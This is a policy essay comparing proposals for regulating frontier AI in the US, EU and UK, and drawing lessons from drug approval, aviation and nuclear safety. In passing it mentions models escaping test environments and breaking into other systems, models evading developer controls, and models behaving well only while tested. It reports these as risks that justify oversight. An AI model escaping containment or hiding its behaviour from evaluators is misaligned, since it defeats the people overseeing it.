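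In October Politico published details of a confidential bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. The bill would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically assess developers and their models, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. At the department's request, a federal judge could then order the developer to stop releasing or using the model. The bill would bar other federal agencies from suspending a model themselves.

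To succeed in court, the government would need to show a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. California uses the same two numbers to define the risks that companies must assess, but the test for stopping a model would be much harder to meet, mainly because the risk must be imminent.

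Suppose one model has a 90% chance of killing 60 people next week, and another has a 1% chance of killing a million people in the next two years. The second model's expected death toll is far higher (10,000 versus 54), but the government would find it easier to block the first. The AI dangers that worry people most look more like the second.

The draft would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluations, which are the core of SB 53. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

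Six weeks after the leak, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed much stronger measures based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter article *AI*, a company would have to assess a frontier model whenever it began training the model or using it internally. Government or licensed private testers could block both releases and internal training. Companies could not further train or deploy models that crossed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety.

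Amodei now wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can add to. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the regulations. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, agrees on both points and would let federal law override state law only on the specific matters it covers. Liability makes a company consider harm to other people, which Acemoglu and Lensman found firms otherwise leave out of their decisions. But it is a poor safeguard against the largest disasters, because no company can pay for damage greater than its worth.

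The newest idea, a speed limit, would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which still allows the model to do safety and security work. If a company produced such a model every six months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research about 8% of the time, and a 90-day wait about half the time. Researchers could still use the previous model, so their work would slow by less than these percentages.

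A waiting period is useful only if somebody examines the model during it. METR's 16-week lag in reviewing Anthropic's July models was longer than even the 90-day wait. Reviewers inside the company could work faster, but in 14 days they could do little beyond running checks they had prepared in advance.

Anthropic has also taken more expensive steps. It has delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse. Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, so Anthropic could end them, and his principles would not bind anyone without a law.

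### A ban on the most dangerous systems

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published its own model law, the *AI Threat Prevention Act* by Hamza Chaudhry, on 4 December. The act would require AI systems to pass independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed them, and would ban the most dangerous systems. According to its summary, no federal law requires a risk evaluation even before release.

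The words "used or deployed" mean that a model must be tested before even the company's own staff can start working with it. Testing a sufficiently dangerous system may itself be dangerous, as OpenAI found, and people would have to build the system before they could test it. The outright ban avoids this problem, but a legislature would have to describe the forbidden systems before anyone had seen one. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria could describe them in advance because they knew what the organism would be made of. Defining an AI system by its abilities is much harder, because developers often discover those abilities only after training.

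The table compares the main rules and proposals. New York's law is close to California's.

| Rule or proposal | Models covered | When assessment happens | Who checks | Internal use | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | By release | Mostly the company | Framework and summaries | Nobody under this law |
| EU AI Act and Code | Above 10^25 operations | During development and by release | Company, outside evaluators, AI Office | Mainly through the Code | European Commission |
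| White House reviews | Undefined in July 2026 | Before release | Federal government | No | Nobody, if the reviews are truly voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | The most advanced, with duties that vary by developer size | Continuing | Independent auditors | Containment language proposed in August | Not among the duties its sponsors announced |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Advanced models | Periodically | Registered evaluators | A judge could suspend use | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
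| Amodei's principles | Companies at or near the frontier | At the start of training and of internal use | Government or licensed testers, embedded evaluators | Yes | The testers |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Dangerous AI systems | Before use or deployment | Independent testers | Yes | The law itself, through tests and bans |

### Ten gaps in Britain

Britain has one of the best public teams for testing AI, the AI Security Institute, but no law on frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that the institute "is not a regulator" and depends on companies' cooperation. The institute can't require companies to show it a model before release or tell it about an incident. If it thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, the law doesn't oblige the company to act.

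The committee counted ten gaps:

1. no definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable
2. no legal right of access to models
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims
4. too little control over training, containment and internal use
5. no duty to provide safety evidence before release
6. no compulsory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. too few safeguards for releases that can't be reversed
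9. inadequate liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

Copying California's SB 53 would help most with incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Copying Europe's law would add access to models and the power to restrict them. Neither would close the first gap, because both laws leave companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Kent criticized the physicists who reviewed particle colliders for making that decision themselves. The committee says such decisions must rest with the government, which is accountable to Parliament.

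British law also has limited reach. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so Britain could restrict the sale of a model but could rarely control how its developer trained it. Britain could do even less about models whose weights anyone can download, and the committee notes that Chinese companies are releasing more and more of these. The committee therefore recommends an international convention alongside domestic measures such as a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public and criminal penalties for misuse.

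According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the British government has indicated that it wants international principles before a dedicated AI bill. It plans to seek agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. If the bill waits for the agreement, all ten gaps could remain open in the meantime.

### One model, three months

A hypothetical case shows how the rules differ in practice. A large Californian company starts training a model on 1 February 2027, using 2 × 10^26 operations. Its staff begin using the model on 1 April, partly to help build a successor. On 1 May the model escapes from a test environment and gets into another company's computers, but nobody is hurt. Its developer releases the model in the United States and Europe on 1 July.

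| Rule or proposal | Training starts, 1 February | Staff use begins, 1 April | Break-in, 1 May | Release, 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework already published | Company follows its framework; a summary may reach the state only at the end of June | Report within 15 days, but only in some cases | Publish a summary of the risk assessment |
| EU AI Act and Code | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing the model will pass 10^25 operations | Evaluate at set points | Probably report within five days | Report to the AI Office |
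| White House reviews | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Government evaluation beforehand, if the company takes part |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Nothing specific | An assessment, if one happens to be due | Court action only if a catastrophe is imminent | The same |
| Amodei's principles | Risk assessment; testers can block training | New assessment; no work on the successor for 60 to 90 days | Disclose it if serious | Testers can block release |
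| AI Threat Prevention Act | Illegal if the system is of a banned kind | Only after independent tests | Tests already done | Tests already done |

Under current laws, the company could use the model for three months before an outsider had to see a full assessment of it. The White House review might begin a few weeks before that. Only Amodei's principles and the AI Threat Prevention Act would require an assessment by 1 April, the day the model started to influence its successor. Amodei's waiting period would end between 31 May and 30 June, so for most of the three months staff could use the model, but not to work on its successor. Under Anthropic's own 14-day rule, that work could begin on 15 April.

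The break-in exposes a flaw in California's law. A company must report a loss of control that causes death or injury. Otherwise, the main ground for a report is that the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company could argue that an ordinary break-in doesn't qualify, so a law meant to gather evidence could miss the most informative event of the three months. The FRONTIER Act would create a federal reporting duty, whose value would also depend on how it defines what must be reported.

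The result also depends on how efficiently the company trains. If it had built an equally capable model with 8 × 10^25 operations, the European duties would be the same, but California would no longer require a risk summary for that model on release.

### Too weak or too heavy?

Many safety advocates think most of these proposals would stop very little. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for binding government standards and for independent evaluations before both internal and external deployment. It argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Karpf thinks the present situation, in which a few unrestrained companies race for customers and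 investors, is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

The 2026 incidents support these proposals on timing, because the harm at Hugging Face happened before release, when most existing rules require the least. But binding standards are only as good as the tests behind them, and METR's difficulty in measuring Anthropic's pace shows how immature those tests are. A licensing system for AI could become largely procedural, as Parson found had happened with older kinds of technology assessment.

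Opponents of regulation worry more about its cost. Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and suggested that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Investors seem less alarmed. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published his principles, though the rise may have had other causes. The main proposals also focus on a handful of large companies, so they would place few direct burdens on small ones.

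A better argument for caution about requiring assessments is that testers who can block models will sometimes block safe ones. Suppose that one frontier model in 100 is dangerous, and that testers catch 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly block 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, they would block nine dangerous ones and 99 safe ones. If each wrongly blocked model costs society $1 billion in lost benefits, testing is worthwhile when the average dangerous model would do more than $11 billion in damage. If only one model in 1,000 is dangerous, the average damage would have to exceed $111 billion.

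The power to block models is worth having at either rate if Amodei is right that more capable agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it may not be if the worst realistic outcome is a costly hack. Nobody knows how many models are dangerous or how bad the damage would be, and reports of near misses are one of the few ways to find out. Reporting would burden companies much less than licensing, so even people who think licensing is premature have a reason to want every serious escape reported, including those that hurt nobody and happen before release.

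## How a pre-deployment assessment regime could be built

The laws and bills on frontier AI differ mainly in a few practical choices, such as when a review must happen and who can refuse permission. Anyone designing a review system for reactors, pathogens or AI models faces the same choices. Drug approval is a useful example because governments have required it for decades and researchers have measured some of its costs and failures.

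### How thalidomide changed drug approval

In 1937 an American company began selling a liquid medicine for throat infections. The company had checked its flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI. A 1938 law then required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. The FDA had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180. If it didn't object in time, the company could start selling the drug.

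Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. By the end of 1961, doctors had linked it to severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. In 1960 a company had applied to sell it in the United States, but the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence, and the application was still pending when the reports arrived. The law at the time had therefore kept thalidomide off the American market, as Peltzman (1973) notes in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. But the company had already given the drug to American doctors for experimental use, which was lightly regulated. *Certified Safe* reports 17 abnormal births in the United States.

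In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company could no longer sell a new drug until the FDA had approved it, however long that took. The company also had to show that the drug worked and submit its plans for human trials to the FDA, which could change or stop the trials.

### What triggers a review

Drug regulators review molecules, which stay the same from the laboratory to the pharmacy. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that AI models are not fixed in this way. After approval, somebody can train a model further or connect it to software that lets it do more, and either change can make it more dangerous.

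A trigger can depend on something easy to measure, such as the computing power used in training, or on what the technology can do. With the first kind, developers know in advance whether the rules apply to them, but the trigger goes out of date, as California's threshold for AI models has. The second kind is closer to the actual danger, but nobody knows whether the rules apply until someone has built and tested the model.

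A regulator could combine a computing threshold with testing. Developers above a low threshold would register and run a short set of tests, and worrying results would trigger a full review. The regulator would also need the power to change the threshold without waiting for a new law.

### Where the gates stand

Requiring approval before research begins can prevent the most harm, but there are no test results to judge yet. This approach suits projects whose end product is plainly unacceptable, such as mirror bacteria. Approval decisions made before release can draw on much better evidence, but the Hugging Face break-in shows that they can come too late. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) adds that thieves may steal a model before its release.

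Drug regulators assess a drug in stages rather than at a single moment, and allow more people to be exposed to it only as the evidence improves. Companies test the drug on animals before giving it to people. Phase I trials then look for basic toxicity, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers, and phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in hundreds and then thousands of patients.

*Certified Safe* proposes something similar for AI, based mainly on how the United States certifies aircraft. Before training a large model, a developer would need an authorisation that specified the timetable, the security measures and how capable the model should be at each stage. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for using the model, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The final certificate would set conditions on use.

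Capability forecasts may be the most useful part of this plan. If a model is much more capable than its developer predicted, the developer probably chose safeguards for a weaker model, as OpenAI did before its models escaped. The regulator could then stop the training run until the developer had revised its safety plan. Early internal use could also resemble a phase I trial, with only a few staff using the model, no internet access and no work on the model's successor.

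### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 projects and can reach a firm conclusion about 60 of them. The other 40 go ahead if the regulator must prove danger, but wait if developers must prove safety.

Putting the burden on developers also produces more evidence. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a regulator usually demands more proof than a company would want for its own decision, so the company runs more tests. But nobody can prove anything completely safe, so the rules must state how much evidence is enough. They can reasonably require less when a mistake would be small and reversible.

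The regulator should see the test plan before the results, as the FDA does. Otherwise a developer could run many tests and report only the favourable ones. An AI model may learn to behave well when someone is testing it, so besides test results, reviewers would need evidence from inside the model, from limited use and from attempts to defeat its safeguards.

### Who assesses, who pays and who can stop the work

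Drug companies run and pay for their own trials, while the FDA checks the plans and data and inspects the factories. The people who expect to profit therefore bear the cost and supply the expertise. This arrangement works only if the regulator has enough skilled staff to find mistakes. Carpenter and Ezell report that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people assessing Anthropic.

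If companies choose and pay their own assessors, the assessors have a reason to be lenient. A levy on the whole industry, with the regulator assigning the assessors, would weaken that incentive. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA whether or not it approves their products, but they still have influence because the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry and Congress must renew the fees every five years. The current fee programme expires on 30 September 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*.

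A regulator's power to refuse permission makes companies take the rest of the process seriously. Even a very profitable drug company wants to keep the regulator's trust, because it usually has other products in development. Fines are a weaker incentive. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that large technology companies often treat them as a routine business expense.

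Officials who can stop a product without a published standard may act arbitrarily. In 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic found the order so hard to apply that it shut the models down, and Fable was unavailable for weeks. In a July commentary, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Cato opposes an FDA for AI, but it concedes that a formal licensing system would at least make decisions more predictable and provide a way to challenge them. A regulator that can stop work should have to give reasons and allow a quick appeal, while the work stays paused.

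### How long a decision may take

The 1962 reform gives some idea of the economic cost of slow approval. Peltzman found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. His model, based on earlier sales of drugs and medical services, predicted about 41 a year without the reform. He estimated that the benefits lost on good drugs far exceeded the money saved on useless ones, and that the net cost was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

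Peltzman cites figures showing that the United States went from introducing 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 to about half as many in 1966–71. A shortage of easy discoveries is an unlikely explanation, because it would have affected other countries too. A more important limitation is that the paper doesn't count any gain in safety. It is good evidence that the new rules held back new drugs, but it can't show whether preventing another thalidomide was worth that loss.

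Critics called the result a "drug lag". A 1985 article from the Cato Institute reports that development times rose from a couple of years to most of a decade. The lag later reversed. In 1992, 70% of new medicines won approval abroad before they did in the United States. Now about 70% win approval in the United States first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, credits the fees that companies began paying in 1992, which came with deadlines and gave the FDA more money for reviews.

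The FDA's review deadlines may have made its drug reviews less reliable. The agency aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed this, according to the Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*, and because the timing of approvals isn't random, drugs approved near a deadline may have differed in other ways. Carpenter and his colleagues recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", as quoted in Psychiatric Times.

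The FDA recently piloted much faster reviews, promising some companies a review in one to two months. A former head of the FDA's new drugs office called this almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS. According to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), the agency awarded 22 vouchers for these reviews but none after May 2026, although the health department says the pilot continues. In November the FDA still had more than 1,000 vacancies after losing many staff in 2025, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

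For a technology that could cause a catastrophe, a missed review deadline should never mean automatic approval. The regulator could instead be required to explain the delay publicly and refund the fee. The regulator could also pause the deadline while the developer gathers missing evidence, so that a poor application doesn't use up the reviewers' time.

### What reopens a decision

Some problems with drugs appear only after approval. A trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of missing a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. If ten million people then take the drug, the side effect will harm about 1,000 of them. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that about a third of new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 later needed significant safety action, most often a stronger warning. Full withdrawal is rarer. *How safe are new drugs?* cites a US figure of 16 withdrawals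 among 548 drugs, or 2.9%.

After approving a drug, regulators collect reports of side effects and ask the company for further studies, but companies often don't finish the studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 study commitments. Once a company can sell its product, it has less reason to look for faults in it. An approval that expired unless the company completed the studies would restore the incentive.

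A serious incident should reopen the decision to approve an AI model, and so should a new technique that makes the model much more capable. A company can then restrict a model that runs on its own computers. A new decision can control little once the weights are published, so the first review has to be stricter for models whose weights will be released.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

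A drug harms mainly the people who take it, and a company can shelve one that fails in trials. But an altered virus can escape from the freezer room where it is stored, and a thief can copy an AI model before its release. An approval system that later withdraws 2.9% of the products it approves may be good enough for drugs, but it would be intolerable for organisms that could start a pandemic.

Drug reviewers also know most of the harms to look for. Many medicines strain the liver, for example, and doctors have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it will occur. Nobody has a complete list of the harms frontier AI could cause, let alone a probability for each. Selling an unapproved drug widely is also hard, because doctors and insurers would notice, whereas a company can use a new AI model internally without telling anyone. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the companies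 supplying computing power could detect large training runs, though cheaper training would make this harder.

The thalidomide case shows why relying on delay is risky. Kelsey's questions protected Americans because other countries were already using the drug and discovered its danger. If the first use of a technology could cause a worldwide disaster, no country can safely wait to see what happens elsewhere.

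### Putting a number on acceptable risk

A regulator also has to decide how safe is safe enough. In aviation, each type of failure that could destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers derived this figure from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. The engineers assumed that an aircraft had about 100 such types of failure, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate.

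As with reactors, operating experience alone can't confirm such a low failure rate. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to fly a billion hours, so engineers estimate the rate by combining the failure rates of the parts.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 1986 safety goals on the risks people already face. Under these goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. Americans then had about a five in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit is about five in ten million. The commission set a similar goal for cancer. Because such small risks are hard to calculate, it also uses a simpler benchmark of one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years, a rate the world's reactors have exceeded.

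The 0.1% rule could in principle apply to a global catastrophe. If the limit on each person's added risk of death is one in two million a year, the same limit applies to the probability of an event that would kill everyone. An event that would kill 100 million of the world's 8 billion people could be up to 80 times as likely, or one in 25,000 a year.

But either limit would allow 4,000 expected deaths a year. A risk that looks tiny to each person can look unacceptable when someone adds up the expected deaths, which is why Kent's proposed limit for particle colliders was hundreds of millions of times stricter. Choosing between these methods is a moral decision, and governments should make it before a particular project has supporters.

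Even an agreed numerical risk limit is hard to apply without an accident record. AI has no standard parts with known failure rates, and a model may work around a safeguard. AI companies have mostly avoided setting such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies, and all got less than 25% for defining how much risk they would accept.

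Aviation offers a partial solution. Its regulators require stricter development and checking of flight software when a failure would be more serious, instead of trying to calculate how often the software will fail. An AI regulator could likewise require specific safeguards when a system has a dangerous ability, and set limits on events it can count, such as escapes from test environments. These rules would be less exact than a probability of catastrophe, but inspectors could check whether a company had complied.

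### When a delay is worth it

Suppose a technology would save 10,000 lives a month once in use, but might also cause a catastrophe that killed 100 million people. A six-month review would cost 60,000 lives. It is worth doing if

Δp × 100,000,000 > 6 × 10,000,

where Δp is the amount by which the review lowers the probability of catastrophe. The review therefore pays if it cuts the risk by more than 0.06 percentage points.

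A review must remove a larger share of the danger when the starting risk is lower. If the technology has a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, the review needs to remove only 6% of the danger to prevent as many deaths as it causes. If the chance is 0.1%, it must remove 60%. If the chance is below 0.06%, even a perfect review would cause more deaths than it prevented. So someone who accepts these figures, puts the risk at 1% and still opposes the review must think it would remove less than 6% of the danger.

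A review can pay overall and still be too long. In this invented example, the reviewers find the most obvious problems first:

| Month of review | Cut in risk, percentage points | Expected lives saved | Lives lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
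| 6 | 0.002 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Testing for the full six months would save a net 49,000 lives, but stopping after three would save a net 65,000. Nobody could measure such small changes in risk precisely. Assessors should therefore do the most informative tests first and regularly ask what they are likely to learn from another month.

Developers can also shorten the delay by running the review in parallel with other work. If four of the six months overlap with work that has to happen anyway, the review delays the benefits by only two months, and the required cut in risk falls to 0.02 percentage points. Makers of COVID-19 vaccines overlapped the phases of their trials and began production before approval. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated approval of the vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The disease was killing very large numbers of people by then, so each month of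 delay would have done far more harm than in the example.

### How assessment regimes fail

Paper compliance is easy to overlook because a company can have every required document and still promise little. Stelling and colleagues checked the 12 AI companies' policies against 65 criteria based on practice in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the weakness was avoidable. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do better or worse in practice.

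Tests can also miss the hazard. Rats and mice are fairly resistant to the birth defects that thalidomide causes in people. An article from the Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who think that even the 1962 rules would not have kept the drug off the American market. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a similar problem in medical AI. A tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Testing in several settings helps, as does paying outsiders to look for dangers that aren't on the official list.

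A regulator can be captured, meaning that it comes to share the aims of the industry it oversees, even without bribery. Reviewers may hope to work for the companies later, as Karpf warned, or may hear from applicants about delays every day but almost never hear from the people a bad product would harm. Separating regulation from promoting the industry helps, as does publishing reviewers' disagreements. Politicians can also distort decisions by punishing companies they dislike or hurrying projects they favour.

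Strict rules may also drive work to other countries. After the United States tightened its drug rules in 1962, American companies increasingly launched new drugs abroad first. Americans remained protected from drugs that the FDA hadn't approved, but a pandemic that starts in a foreign laboratory can still reach them. Countries could reduce the incentive to move by recognising one another's reviews and refusing to buy products that haven't been reviewed. For pathogens and AI, they would also need to cooperate on reviewing research that never leads to a product.

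In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson credits the good safety records of aviation and nuclear power partly to layers of backup equipment and to the small number of competent organisations that run standardised systems and learn from one another's mistakes. Frontier AI also has few leading developers, but their systems change too quickly for one year's experience to be a reliable guide to the next.

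### Liability, insurance and resilience

Making developers pay for harm, which some people prefer to requiring advance approval, works well only for accidents that a company can afford. It uses what developers know about their own products, but it gives a company too little reason to avoid damage greater than its own worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion because it can't lose more than it has. It therefore has a financial reason to count only 1% of the harm.

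Compulsory insurance would make someone other than the developer examine the risk. In the 19th century, American insurers inspected steam boilers and refused to cover dangerous ones. They could do this because boilers exploded often enough for them to learn the causes, and no single explosion could ruin them. For nuclear accidents, US law limits what plant owners must pay, and their shared insurance provides about $16 billion. The Fukushima disaster has cost well over $100 billion. Insurance could improve everyday safety at AI companies and laboratories, but insurers can't set a sensible price for a catastrophe that has never happened and that would bankrupt them.

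Societal resilience means making society better able to withstand harm, whatever its source. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend on making every model safe or keeping models from people who would misuse them. They also think institutions need reform. If AI discovers drugs faster than trials can test them, for example, they would look for faster ways to test drugs instead of accepting the delay or assuming superintelligence will remove it.

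Resilience is most valuable where review is weakest. Better security updates and backup power help against an attack by a foreign group that no domestic regulator could have stopped, and disease monitoring helps against natural outbreaks as well as laboratory accidents. Woollaston reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (2026) that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. But society may also be getting more fragile. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is becoming essential to US critical infrastructure faster than people can protect against the risks.

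Greater resilience would reduce how much review is worthwhile. If better preparation cut the death toll in the break-even example from 100 million to 10 million, the same six-month review would have to reduce the risk by 0.6 percentage points, instead of 0.06, to break even. Governments could then safely allow some technologies sooner. This works only for disasters that people can survive and recover from, and only if the protection is in place before the technology is deployed.
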